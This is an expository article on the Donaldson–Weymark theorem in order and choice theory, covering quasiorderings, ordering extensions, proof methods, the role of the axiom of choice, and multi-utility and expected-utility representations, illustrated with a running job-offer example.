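# The Donaldson–Weymark theorem that every quasiordering is an intersection of orderings

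## What the theorem says

The Donaldson–Weymark theorem is a result about incomplete rankings, part of the mathematics that economists and philosophers use to describe preference. A person can often rank some options but not others, perhaps because a choice is too complicated or too unlike any they have faced. The economists Donaldson and Weymark (1998), in *A quasiordering is the intersection of orderings*, proved that any such ranking, if it meets two mild conditions, consists of exactly the comparisons shared by every ranking in some set of complete rankings. Complete rankings are much easier to handle, so theorists can use the result to study an agent with gaps in its preferences by studying agents without any. The theorem also bears on a dispute about whether a clever trader can exploit an agent with such gaps.

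### Better, worse, tied and unranked

Let R be a relation on a set of options, where x R y means that x is at least as good as y. R is *reflexive* if every option is at least as good as itself. It is *transitive* if x R y and y R z together imply x R z. It is *complete* if, for any two options x and y, at least one of x R y and y R x holds. A *quasiordering* is a relation that is reflexive and transitive. An *ordering* is a complete quasiordering, which ranks all the options but allows ties.

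Terminology varies between authors in ways that can mislead. Blackorby (2018), in *Preordering*, gives "weak ordering" as another name for a quasiordering, which may be incomplete, while Caradonna and Chambers (2023), in *A Note on Invariant Extensions of Preorders*, use "weak order" only for complete quasiorderings.

A quasiordering R allows four cases for any two options x and y. If only x R y holds, x is strictly better, and if only y R x holds, y is strictly better. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y. If neither holds, the pair is *unranked*. An ordering is a quasiordering with no unranked pairs.

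An unranked pair differs from a tie in what happens when one option improves slightly. Suppose someone has two job offers, A as a teacher and B in a laboratory, and finds neither at least as good as the other. The school then raises its salary offer slightly, and the person prefers the improved job, A+, to A. If A and B had been tied, the person would also have to prefer A+ to B, however small the raise. Transitivity gives A+ R B from A+ R A and A R B. It also rules out B R A+, which together with A R B would give A R A+, contradicting the strict preference for A+ over A. But when A and B are unranked, the person can prefer A+ to A and still have no ranking between A+ and B, without violating reflexivity or transitivity.

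If A and B are still unranked after the raise, they were not tied before it, so the test has found a gap. If the raise produces a ranking, they may have been tied or unranked before, so the test can't rule out a gap.

Being unranked also differs from indifference in that it isn't transitive. If x ties with y and y with z, then x ties with z, but A+ is unranked against B, and B against A, even though A+ is better than A. Some authors use one word for both cases. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Paretian Preferences*, counts two options as indifferent whenever neither is strictly preferred, so in one of her examples x is indifferent to z, and z to y, while x is better than y, just as with A+, B and A.

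### Intersections and extensions

The *intersection* of a collection of relations holds between x and y exactly when every relation in the collection does. For a collection of orderings, this means that x is at least as good as y in the intersection just in case x is at least as high as y in each ordering. With that, the theorem is short:

> For every quasiordering R there is a collection of orderings such that, for all options x and y, x R y holds if and only if every ordering in the collection ranks x at least as high as y.

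There is no restriction on how many options there are, or on how many pairs R leaves unranked.

Most of the theorem's content is the requirement that x R y hold if every ordering in the collection puts x at least as high as y. When x R y fails, at least one ordering must therefore put y strictly above x, since orderings are complete. If R leaves x and y unranked, both x R y and y R x fail, so the collection must contain one ordering with x strictly above y and another with y strictly above x. A tie cannot replace either strict ranking, because if one ordering tied x with y and all the others put x on top, x would be at least as high as y in every ordering and the intersection would rank the pair.

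An *ordering extension* of R is an ordering that keeps every weak and every strict preference in R and ranks the remaining pairs in some way. Without the requirement to keep strict preferences, the ordering that ties everything would count as an extension of every R, since it contains every weak preference but no strict ones. Georgescu (2017) notes in *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* that choice theorists use "extension" both with and without this requirement, and that the economist John Duggan calls the stricter notion a "compatible extension". The theorem also holds in the stricter sense. In *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, Andrikopoulos (2017) proves a general result that implies a quasiordering is the intersection of all its ordering extensions.

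Conversely, the intersection of any nonempty collection of orderings is a quasiordering. It is reflexive because every ordering ranks each option at least as high as itself. It is transitive because if every ordering ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every ordering ranks x at least as high as z. It may be incomplete, because two orderings that rank x and y in opposite ways leave that pair unranked. Together with the theorem, this shows that quasiorderings are exactly the relations that can be formed by intersecting orderings. A theorist can therefore describe the same preferences by starting with an agent whose preferences have gaps or with a set of complete rankings.

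### The example in full

For A+, A and B the whole matter fits in a small table. Three options admit thirteen orderings when ties count. Five of these put A above A+ and three tie them, which leaves five ordering extensions of the original relation:

| Ordering, best first | A+ against B | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B | A+ higher | A higher |
| A+, A tied with B | A+ higher | tied |
| A+, B, A | A+ higher | B higher |
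| A+ tied with B, A | tied | B higher |
| B, A+, A | B higher | B higher |

The first and last orderings are enough to give the original relation as their intersection. Both rank A+ above A, so the intersection does too. One ranks A+ and A above B and the other ranks B above both, so the intersection leaves B unranked against either.

Any representation drawn from these five must also include the first and last, because only the first has A above B and only the last has B above A+. The middle three alone intersect to a complete ordering, with A+ above B above A, because some of them tie a pair that others rank, but no two rank a pair in opposite directions. The theorem guarantees that a representation exists, but not that it is unique. Adding any combination of the middle three to the first and last leaves the intersection unchanged, so eight different collections of extensions represent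 the same agent. Allowing orderings that are not extensions gives still more. For example, the ordering with B on top and A+ tied with A below it can replace the last one, since the first already keeps A+ strictly above A.

In her version of the example, Knoblauch assigns the three options the pairs (8, 3), (7, 2) and (5, 4). She counts one option as better than another when its pair is at least as large in both places and not identical. Ranking the options by their first numbers gives A+, A, B, and ranking them by their second numbers gives B, A+, A, which are the same two orderings as before.

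### A society for every quasiordering

The intersection has an interpretation in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. If each ordering in the collection belongs to one member of a society, the intersection is what economists call the *Pareto relation*, under which x is at least as good as y for the society when every member finds x at least as good as y. Knoblauch's *Characterizing Paretian Preferences* (2003) describes a committee that prefers one alternative to another when, in a vote on the pair, every member votes for the first or abstains. If everyone abstains, the result is a tie. As examples of such arrangements, the paper mentions the permanent members of the UN Security Council, clubs whose members can blackball applicants, and the consuls of ancient Rome, who served in pairs and could act only together.

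The preferences of the person with the job offers can be represented by two orderings, with one offer ranked above another only when both orderings agree. One ordering ranks A+ first, then A, then B, and the other ranks B first, then A+, then A. Both rank A+ above A because of the raise, but they differ on how B compares with each.

According to the theorem, every quasiordering, whatever its gaps, is the Pareto relation of some society whose members each rank all the options. The easy converse is that the Pareto relation of any such society is a quasiordering, possibly with gaps. If there are finitely many options, the society can be finite too, since only finitely many orderings exist. Candeal (2023), in *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings*, shows that two members always suffice for a relation without ties on five or fewer options, but not always for more. With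 infinitely many options, the society may have to be infinite.

The theorem supplies a set of rankings but no reason to think that anything in the agent corresponds to them. Even in this small example, eight different collections work, so it would be odd to insist that one of them is the agent's real committee.

The orderings in the intersection may also lack desirable properties that the original relation has. One of Caradonna and Chambers's examples can be read as a choice between two prizes, a and b, on various days. The agent prefers a on any given day to b on the day before or the day after, but has no ranking between a and b on the same day. Moving both prizes one day later never changes the agent's ranking. Suppose an ordering extension with this same property puts b on Monday at least as high as a on Monday. Then it also puts b on Tuesday at least as high as a on Tuesday. But it must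 put a on Monday above b on Tuesday, and a on Tuesday above b on Monday, so the rankings form a cycle, which is impossible in an ordering. Every ordering extension with this property therefore puts a above b on the same day. The Donaldson–Weymark theorem still holds because other extensions put b above a on Monday, but they lack this property. If the intersection included only extensions with the property, it would rank a above b on the same day, though the agent does not. In another example, with infinite sequences of prizes, Caradonna and Chambers find a relation that respects a similar condition on timing but has no ordering extension that respects it.

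### Where the theorem came from

The theorem's origins go back to 1930, when Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order extends to a linear order. A partial order is a ranking without ties that may leave some pairs unranked, and a linear order is a partial order that ranks every pair. If a partial order leaves x and y unranked, it has one linear extension with x above y and another with y above x. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller used this fact in 1941 to prove that every partial order is the intersection of linear orders, which is the Donaldson–Weymark theorem for relations without ties.

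Economists need to allow ties, though, because people are often indifferent between different things. If x and y are tied in R, no linear order can keep both x R y and y R x. Bengt Hansson proved in 1968 that every quasiordering has an ordering extension, which is a version of Szpilrajn's result that allows ties. Kenneth Arrow had published a stronger result by 1951. Arrow's lemma, as Andrikopoulos states it, is that for any set of options that are all unranked against each other, and any ordering of that set, the whole relation has an ordering extension that includes that ordering. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) credits the basic extension result to Arrow and Hansson together, and adds that the extension need not create any new ties. In the job example, three of the five extensions create none. Applying Arrow's lemma to one unranked pair at a time yields every ordering that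 the intersection theorem needs, so the theorem could have been proved decades before anyone published it.

In 1976 Kotaro Suzumura showed that a relation has an ordering extension exactly when it has no cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. This condition, now called Suzumura consistency, is weaker than transitivity. According to Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, Donaldson and Weymark based their 1998 proof on this result. They added to the extension theorems by showing that a quasiordering can be recovered as the intersection of a suitable set of its ordering extensions. A single ordering extension is generally not enough, because it also ranks the pairs that the original left unranked and doesn't show which rankings were added.

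Duggan obtained the result at about the same time, in a 1997 working paper that became *A general extension theorem for binary relations* (1999). His theorem is much broader and includes the theorems of Szpilrajn, Hansson, Suzumura, Dushnik and Miller, and Donaldson and Weymark as special cases. As Georgescu states it, if a relation is consistent in Suzumura's sense, the intersection of its complete and transitive extensions is the original relation plus whatever transitivity forces. This still holds when the extensions must all come from a special class, provided the class meets two conditions. One is roughly that adding a single new ranking to a relation in the class, with its consequences under transitivity, always gives another relation in the class. Rankings that treat all days alike fail that condition, since adding a ranking for Monday alone treats Monday differently.

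Bossert showed that the 1998 theorem follows from Dushnik and Miller's 1941 theorem in a few elementary steps. He treated each group of tied options as a single option, applied the 1941 theorem to the resulting set, and then restored the ties.

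## How the theorem is proved

The theorem states only that R is the intersection of some collection of orderings, and this has a very short proof. A stronger version requires every ordering in the collection to be an ordering extension, so that it also keeps the strict preferences in R. That version is harder to prove, and its proof for arbitrary infinite sets relies on a form of the axiom of choice, which the short proof does not need.

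### Two-level rankings

For any option z, we can form an ordering by putting the options at least as good as z in a top group and all the others in a bottom group, with options in the same group tied. This ordering contains R, meaning that it ranks x at least as high as y whenever x R y. If x R y and y is in the top group, then y R z, so x R z by transitivity and x is in the top group too. If y is in the bottom group, x ranks at least as high whichever group it is in.

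We make one such ranking for every option. Each contains R, so their intersection does too. Conversely, if x is at least as high as y in every ranking, this holds in the ranking built from y. R is reflexive, so y R y, which puts y on top in that ranking. Then x must also be on top, which means x R y. The intersection is therefore exactly R.

For the job offers, with A+ preferred to A and B unranked against both, the three rankings are:

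| Built from | Top | Bottom | A+ against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ | A, B | A+ higher |
| A | A+, A | B | tied |
| B | B | A+, A | tied |

The first ranking puts A+ above B and the third puts B above A+, so the intersection leaves them unranked. It also leaves A and B unranked, because the second ranking puts A above B and the third puts B above A. All three rankings put A+ at least as high as A, and the first puts it strictly higher, so the intersection ranks A+ above A.

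The person strictly prefers A+ to A, but the last column shows that two of the three rankings tie them, so only the first is an ordering extension. With a second raise, there would be three versions of the teaching job, each strictly better than the last. A ranking with only two levels must tie at least two of them, so none of the rankings would be an ordering extension.

### Keeping the strict preferences

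The stronger version follows if, whenever x R y fails, some ordering extension of R puts y strictly above x. The intersection of all the ordering extensions then excludes every pair not in R, and it contains R because each extension does.

Donaldson and Weymark based their proof on Suzumura's theorem. According to Andrikopoulos, they used the half stating that every consistent relation has an ordering extension. The proof below is a reconstruction that uses the same approach, and its details may differ from the 1998 text.

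Under that theorem, a relation has an ordering extension exactly when it is Suzumura consistent, which means it has no "bad" cycle (a cycle of weak preferences in which at least one is strict). Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove both directions in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. An inconsistent relation has no ordering extension, because the extension would have to keep every preference in the bad cycle, including the strict one, and no ordering contains such a cycle. If the relation is consistent, they add every preference that reflexivity and transitivity force. The result is a quasiordering, and the additions cancel no strict preference, since a chain from x to y that cancelled a strict preference for y over x would complete a bad cycle. By Hansson's theorem, the quasiordering has an ordering extension, which also extends the original relation.

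Let R be a quasiordering in which x R y fails. If y R x holds, then y is strictly better than x, and every ordering extension of R also ranks y strictly above x. At least one such extension exists because every transitive relation is Suzumura consistent.

If y R x fails as well, the two options are unranked. Add the single preference "y over x" to R and call the result R′. The new preference could only cancel a strict preference for x over y, and R has none, so R′ keeps all the strict preferences in R. It also has no bad cycle:

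- A cycle that doesn't use the new preference lies entirely in R. Transitivity then makes every step in it a tie, so it contains no strict preference.
- A cycle that uses the new preference goes from y to x and must eventually return to y. The steps from x to the first return to y all belong to R, so transitivity gives x R y, which is false.

R′ is therefore Suzumura consistent, so it has an ordering extension. This ordering ranks y strictly above x and also extends R, which completes the proof.

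The job offers show why Suzumura's theorem is convenient here. To find an ordering extension with A strictly above B, we add "A over B". The new relation has A+ over A and A over B but doesn't rank A+ against B, so it isn't transitive. Hansson's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but Suzumura's does. The new relation's only ordering extension is A+, A, B. Adding "B over A+" instead similarly gives B, A+, A. Every representation by ordering extensions must include these two orderings.

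The proof treats unranked pairs one at a time because an ordering extension can't always accommodate several new preferences at once. Alcantud (2008), in *Conditional ordering extensions*, gives an example in which each option is a pair of numbers, and one option is at least as good as another if it is at least as large in both places. Let a = (1, ½), b = (0, 1), c = (0, 2) and d = (½, ½). This relation doesn't rank a against b, or c against d. Ranking options by the first number plus four times the second gives an ordering extension with b above a, and ranking them by four times the first number plus the second gives one with d above c. No ordering extension can do both. Since a is better than d and c is better than b, such an extension would have to put b above a, a above d, d above c and c above b, which is a cycle. Alcantud proves that a finite list of new strict preferences fits into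 one ordering extension exactly when the list creates no cycle of this kind.

### Removing the ties first

Bossert proves the same result using partial orders, which have no ties. The proof groups each option with everything tied with it. One group ranks above another if some member of the first is strictly better than some member of the second. By transitivity, it makes no difference which members one compares. This relation between groups is a partial order, so by Dushnik and Miller's theorem it is the intersection of a collection of linear orders.

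Each of these linear orders gives an ordering of the original options, with x at least as high as y if R ties them or x's group is above y's. Suppose that the person with the job offers gets another offer, A′, from a second school and finds it exactly as good as A. The groups are A+ alone, A with A′, and B alone. The linear order that ranks the groups in that sequence gives the ordering with A+ first, A and A′ tied below it, and B last.

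These orderings contain R, and they are ordering extensions because they rank different groups strictly. Their intersection contains no pairs outside R. Suppose x is at least as high as y in all of them. If x and y are tied under R, then x R y already holds. Otherwise x's group is above y's in every linear order, and therefore in the partial order. Some member of x's group is then strictly better than some member of y's, so x is strictly better than y by transitivity.

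Dushnik and Miller's argument, as Andrikopoulos describes it, also deals with the unranked pairs one at a time. The two proofs of the 1998 theorem therefore share their central idea and differ mainly in how they handle ties. The reconstructed proof leaves the ties in place and needs an extension theorem that covers relations with ties, including some that aren't transitive. Bossert's proof needs only a theorem about partial orders and some elementary bookkeeping.

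Bossert's proof also gives a slightly stronger result, because its orderings tie two options only if R already ties them. In the original three-option example, it uses only the three extensions without ties, while the other proof allows all five. Bossert mainly wanted to illustrate a general method for transferring results from partial orders to quasiorderings. Peter Fishburn had used this method in 1973 to derive Hansson's theorem from Szpilrajn's.

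### Building a single extension

Both proofs depend on theorems that extend a relation to a single complete ranking. This is easy on a finite set. One repeatedly picks an option that no other remaining option beats and puts it next on the list, together with anything tied with it, until nothing remains. Computer scientists call this topological sorting. The list of job offers can start with B, followed by A+ and then A, or with A+, followed by A and B in either order. A finite set always contains an unbeaten option, because otherwise repeatedly moving to a strictly better option would eventually lead back to an earlier one, and a quasiordering has no such cycle.

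An infinite set may have no unbeaten option to start from. Szpilrajn's method instead ranks one unranked pair at a time. When it puts x over y, it also puts k over l whenever k R x and y R l, as transitivity requires. For example, putting A over B also puts A+ over B. The resulting relation is still transitive and keeps all the earlier strict preferences, for the same reason as in the proof with R′.

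If the options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then so can the pairs of options. One can then go through the pairs in order and rank each one that earlier steps have left unranked. Together, the preferences from all the stages form an ordering extension. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) uses a similar step-by-step construction to obtain linear extensions without the axiom of choice in countable cases.

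For larger sets, the usual proof relies on Zorn's lemma. A set of relations is a chain if, for any two of them, one contains the other. By the lemma, a collection of relations has a maximal member, one that no other member contains, if for every chain in the collection some member contains all the relations in the chain.

Bossert and Suzumura apply Zorn's lemma to the quasiorderings that extend R. They combine all the preferences in any chain of these into one relation. This relation is transitive, because if it has x over y and y over z, some single member of the chain has both preferences and so also has x over z. It also keeps the strict preferences in R, because all its preferences come from members of the chain, and no member has a preference that would cancel one. The lemma then gives a maximal quasiordering that extends R. This quasiordering must be complete, because if it left any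 pair unranked, Szpilrajn's method would produce a larger one. The proof shows that an ordering extension exists, but not how it ranks any particular pair that R left unranked.

### How much choice the proof needs

Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of nonempty sets there is a function that selects one element from each. Most mathematicians accept the axiom, but it gives no rule for making the selections. The two-level proof doesn't use the axiom, because each ranking is defined explicitly in terms of R and one option.

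Szpilrajn's theorem, which set theorists call the order-extension principle, doesn't need the full axiom of choice either. It follows from the Boolean prime ideal theorem, a result about algebras of logical propositions that is weaker than that axiom. Felgner and Truss (1999), in *The independence of the Prime Ideal Theorem from the Order-Extension Principle*, proved that the order-extension principle doesn't imply the Boolean prime ideal theorem.

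The order-extension principle in turn implies that every set has a linear order, since one can start with all its elements unranked. According to *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (2026), Mathias showed that the converse also can't be proved from the standard axioms without choice.

Still, the principle does require some choice. It implies that the elements of any collection of finite nonempty sets can be put in one linear order, and taking the lowest element of each set then selects one element from every set. Set theory without the axiom of choice doesn't guarantee that such a selection exists.

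These results are about linear extensions, which Bossert's proof uses. Ordering extensions may add ties, which sometimes makes them much easier to find. If no two different options are ranked, the ordering that ties everything is an ordering extension and requires no choice, whereas a linear extension would have to rank the whole set without ties. The strength of Szpilrajn's theorem therefore doesn't settle exactly how much choice the version with ties needs.

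But allowing ties doesn't always make an explicit ordering available. Alcantud discusses rankings of infinite utility streams, which assign a level of welfare to every future generation. In one well-known quasiordering, stream x is at least as good as stream y if, after some rearrangement of finitely many generations in y, every generation has at least as much in x. Its ordering extensions are exactly the orderings that satisfy two ethical conditions: rearranging finitely many generations makes no difference, and a stream is better if some generations gain and none lose. The extension theorem guarantees that such orderings exist, but Alcantud cites a result by William Zame that nobody can explicitly describe one. The two-level rankings of the same streams are all explicit, and their intersection is exactly the original quasiordering. This is possible because they tie many streams that the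 quasiordering ranks strictly.

Intersecting all the ordering extensions avoids having to select one for each missing preference. The stronger proof then needs only as much of the axiom of choice as it takes to show that the required extensions exist.

### Machine-checked proofs

Isabelle is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Extension Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2019) added a proof of the extension theorem to Isabelle's public archive, and Stevens generalised it in 2021. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) includes Szpilrajn's theorem, Suzumura's result that a relation has an ordering extension if and only if it is consistent, and a proof that every quasiordering has an ordering extension with no new ties.

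The intersection theorem isn't among them, but the main results used to prove it are. One checked lemma states that if y R x fails, adding "x over y" and its consequences to R gives a quasiordering that contains R and keeps its strict preferences. Together with the extension theorem, this shows that for each preference missing from R, some ordering extension of R also lacks it. The intersection theorem follows almost immediately.

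Zeller and Stevens also object to Bossert and Suzumura's claim that a theorem combining Suzumura's result with Arrow's lemma generalises Szpilrajn's theorem. According to the combined theorem, if a relation is consistent and leaves a set of options unranked, even after one adds everything transitivity forces, then any ordering of that set is part of some ordering extension of the relation. Zeller and Stevens point out that this extension may contain new ties elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a partial order extends to a linear order, as Szpilrajn's original theorem does. They tried to strengthen the combined theorem but did not succeed. The disagreement is partly about names, since Bossert and Suzumura also use "Szpilrajn's theorem" for the version that allows ties. It doesn't affect the intersection theorem, which also allows ties.

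### Why transitivity cannot be dropped

Suzumura's theorem gives ordering extensions to some relations that aren't transitive, but none of these relations is an intersection of orderings. Let x be better than y and y better than z, with x and z unranked. Bossert and Suzumura use this example of a consistent relation that isn't transitive. Its only ordering extension ranks x first, y second and z third, so the intersection of its ordering extensions includes a preference for x over z that the original relation lacks.

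Using orderings that don't keep the strict preferences doesn't help, because every ordering that contains the relation ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, and therefore x at least as high as z. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, state generally that a transitive relation containing R must also contain every pair that transitivity forces from R. The two-level construction fails at its first step because only y and z are at least as good as z, so the ranking built from z puts x below y even though x is better than y.

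The restriction matters because transitivity can be questioned when preferences are incomplete. Bossert and colleagues argue that someone who weakly prefers x to y and y to z has good reason not to rank z above x, but can sensibly leave x and z unranked. Preferences that follow this weaker rule may not be an intersection of orderings.

The theorem needs the whole relation to be transitive, not just strict preference. Suppose x is better than y, y ties with z, and x and z are unranked. Strict preference is trivially transitive here, because there are no two strict preferences to chain together. But every ordering that contains the relation ranks x at least as high as z, so their intersection does too, and the relation can't be an intersection of orderings.

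Ties that aren't transitive can cause a worse failure. In a well-known example by Duncan Luce, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference that 0.1 grams of sugar makes. Suppose the drinker counts any two cups that taste the same as tied, but prefers a cup with no sugar to one with 10 grams. A chain of ties then leads from the sweet cup to the plain one, and the strict preference for the plain cup completes a bad cycle, so by Suzumura's theorem there is no ordering extension. The Donaldson–Weymark theorem does apply if the drinker instead leaves such cups unranked and prefers the less sweet of two cups whenever the difference in sugar exceeds a fixed threshold. Those preferences are transitive because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that exceeds it too.

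## From orderings to sets of utility functions

The Donaldson–Weymark theorem delivers orderings, but economists usually work with numbers. A *utility function* for an ordering gives each option a real number, with x at least as high as y exactly when x's number is at least as large. A *multi-utility representation* of a quasiordering R is a set U of functions such that, for all options x and y,

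> x R y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in U.

For the job offers, two functions are enough, one for each of the two orderings whose intersection gives the original preferences:

| Function | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 3 |

### Orderings without utility functions

If the options can be numbered x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, every ordering of them has a utility function. Give the nth option a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and let u(x) be the total weight of all the options that x is at least as high as. If x is at least as high as y, then by transitivity every option counted in y's total is also counted in x's. If x is strictly higher, x's total also includes the weight of x itself, which y's total lacks. On a finite or countable set, replacing each ordering in the intersection with its utility function therefore gives a multi-utility representation.

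This can fail on an uncountable set. Suppose someone scores jobs from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for pay. They always prefer the safer job, and they compare pay only when two jobs are equally safe. This is the *lexicographic order* on the unit square. It is complete and has no ties, yet it has no utility function. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) gives the classic proof. Suppose u were a utility function. At each safety level t, the best-paid job ranks above the worst-paid one, so there is an interval of numbers between u(t, 0) and u(t, 1). Intervals for different safety levels don't overlap, because even the worst-paid job at a higher level ranks above the best-paid job at a lower one. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would be at least as many rational numbers as safety levels. This is impossible because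 the rational numbers are countable and the safety levels are not.

Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that an ordering has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x is above y, some z in Z is no higher than x and no lower than y. No countable set meets this condition in the example, because Z would need a job at every safety level.

The two-level rankings used in the short proof of the theorem avoid this problem. For each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x R z and 0 otherwise. The intersection of these rankings is R, so the functions u_z form a multi-utility representation of R, however many options there are. Even the lexicographic order has one, although no single function represents it. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (*Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, 2015) credit the general result to Evren and Ok (*On the multi-utility representation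 of preference relations*, 2011). Evren and Ok also found that representations by continuous functions exist under surprisingly weak conditions, unless the set of functions must be finite.

### Keeping strict preferences in every function

A single one of these functions can give two options the same value even when one is strictly preferred to the other. Two of the three functions for the job offers tie A+ with A, so someone who maximised the one built from A might accept A when A+ was available.

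A *Richter–Peleg utility*, named after the economists Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, avoids this. It assigns x at least as high a value as y whenever x R y, and a strictly higher value whenever x is strictly better than y. Any option that maximises it is therefore unbeaten, meaning that no available option is strictly better. Both f and g have this property.

Alcantud and colleagues prove that a quasiordering has a multi-utility representation consisting only of Richter–Peleg utilities if and only if it has at least one Richter–Peleg utility. Given such a utility h and any multi-utility representation, replacing each function v in the representation with the functions v + αh, for all positive rational α, produces the required representation. If x is strictly better than y, then v(x) ≥ v(y) and h(x) > h(y), so every v + αh has a higher value at x than at y. If x R y fails, then v(y) > v(x)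 for some v, and v + αh also has a higher value at y than at x when α is small enough.

For the job offers, let h be 2 for A+ and 1 for A and B. The two-level function built from B gives B the value 1 and the others 0. Adding h/4 gives B 1.25, A+ 0.5 and A 0.25. This restores the strict preference for A+ over A and still ranks B highest.

Some quasiorderings have no Richter–Peleg utility. Gorno and Monteiro discuss a test from earlier work that can be stated in terms of two-level rankings. A quasiordering R has a Richter–Peleg utility exactly when there are countably many two-level rankings, each containing R, such that whenever x is strictly better than y, at least one of them puts x on top and y on the bottom. Given such rankings, we can define an option's utility as the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which the nth ranking puts it on top. Conversely, given a Richter–Peleg utility, we can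 make one ranking for each rational number q by putting the options with utility greater than q on top and the rest on the bottom.

The lexicographic order has no Richter–Peleg utility, because for a complete relation such a utility is a utility function, and the lexicographic order has none. So no countable set of functions represents the order, since a weighted sum of them would be a Richter–Peleg utility.

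The quasiordering of infinite utility streams also has no Richter–Peleg utility. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function on these streams both stays the same under finite rearrangements of generations and increases whenever some generations gain and none lose. Gorno and Monteiro point out that such a function would be exactly a Richter–Peleg utility for this quasiordering. The quasiordering therefore has no multi-utility representation whose functions all keep its strict preferences, though it does have ordering extensions and a multi-utility representation.

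Gorno and Monteiro's own theorem also covers relations that aren't transitive. Such a relation has a Richter–Peleg utility exactly when it is Suzumura consistent and its transitive closure, which is a quasiordering, has one.

### What a single function leaves out

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind for lotteries, options that yield different prizes with given probabilities. It represents a person's preferences with a single function whose expected value is higher for p than for q whenever the person strictly prefers p to q, and equal whenever the person is indifferent between them. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that maximising this function always picks an unbeaten lottery, but that the function doesn't show where the gaps are. In the job example, f respects every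 preference the person has, but it would also represent someone with no gaps who prefers both teaching offers to the laboratory. When two options have the same value, the person may be indifferent between them or may not rank them.

A single function can still recover all the unbeaten options in one particular set. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a quasiordering has a Richter–Peleg utility, then for each set with unbeaten options there is a Richter–Peleg utility whose maximisers in that set are exactly those options. When all three jobs are available, A+ and B are unbeaten, so the function must give them equal values. When only A and B are available, it must give A and B equal values. No function that puts A+ above A can do both, so the function has to depend on the set.

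### How many functions are needed

The *order dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of linear orders whose intersection is that partial order. In the job example the dimension is two, since a single linear order ranks every pair.

On a countable set, the order dimension is also the smallest number of functions in a multi-utility representation. Each linear order has a utility function, so n linear orders yield n functions. Conversely, Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, turns n functions into n linear orders. Each order starts with a different function and breaks ties with the remaining functions in cyclic order.

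Toshio Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that the order dimension of a partial order on n options is at most n/2 when n is at least four. Some partial orders on six options reach this bound. For example, suppose the possible perks of a job are a pension, a car and childcare. Three jobs each offer a different perk, and three each offer a different pair. A person considers one job at least as good as another exactly when it includes all the other's perks. Three utility functions represent these preferences, one for each perk, giving 1 to the jobs with that perk and 0 to the rest.

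Two functions are not enough. The job with only a pension is unranked against the job with a car and childcare, so some function must place the pension job higher. Suppose the same function also places the job with only a car above the job with a pension and childcare. Then the pension job is above the car-and-childcare job, which is at least as high as the car job, which is above the pension-and-childcare job, which is at least as high as the pension job. The pension job would rank above itself, so the two pairs need different functions. The same argument applies to any two of the three pairs that consist of a one-perk job and the job with the other two perks, so each pair needs its own function. Candeal uses a six-option example with this structure, and an infinite one that corresponds to jobs with either exactly one perk or all but one from an endless list. The infinite example needs infinitely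 many functions, even though the set of jobs is countable.

On uncountable sets, the order dimension can differ from the number of functions needed. The lexicographic order is a linear order, so its order dimension is one, but no finite set of functions represents it. Candeal's general result therefore includes a separability condition similar to Debreu's. It states that a relation without ties has a finite multi-utility representation exactly when it is the intersection of finitely many linear orders that satisfy this condition.

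A minimal set need not be the only set of orderings whose intersection is the quasiordering. Besides the orderings given by f and g, the job example has three optional ordering extensions, which are given by weighted averages of the two functions. With weight w on f and 1 − w on g, the average gives A+ the value 2 + w, A the value 1 + w and B the value 3 − 2w. When w is below 1/3, B comes first. At 1/3, B ties with A+. B then falls between A+ and A until w reaches 2/3, where B ties with A, and above 2/3 B comes last. The averages therefore produce all five ordering extensions. The three are optional because an average can't reverse a comparison on which both functions agree.

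### Sets of expected utilities

For lotteries, a representation is most useful if its functions are expected utilities, so that a lottery's value is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that complete preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy transitivity, continuity and *independence*. Independence means that a lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when p mixed with any third lottery is at least as good as q mixed with that same lottery in the same proportions.

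The Donaldson–Weymark theorem doesn't yield expected utilities, because its orderings need not satisfy independence or continuity even if the original preferences do. For example, an ordering extension can violate independence by ranking A above B but a coin toss between A+ and B above one between A+ and A. This is possible because the original preferences leave both pairs unranked and adding these two rankings creates no cycle. The two-level functions aren't expected utilities either, since they jump from 0 to 1, while expected utility changes gradually with the probabilities.

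Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok supplied the missing theorem in 2004. In the version given by Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, the prizes form a compact metric space, such as a finite set or all sums of money from $0 to $100. A relation R on the lotteries over these prizes is reflexive, transitive, continuous and independent if and only if there is a set U of continuous functions on the prizes such that, for all lotteries p and q,

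> p R q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U,

where E(u, p) is the expected value of u under p. Continuity here means that if pₙ R qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p R q. The only assumption dropped from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is completeness.

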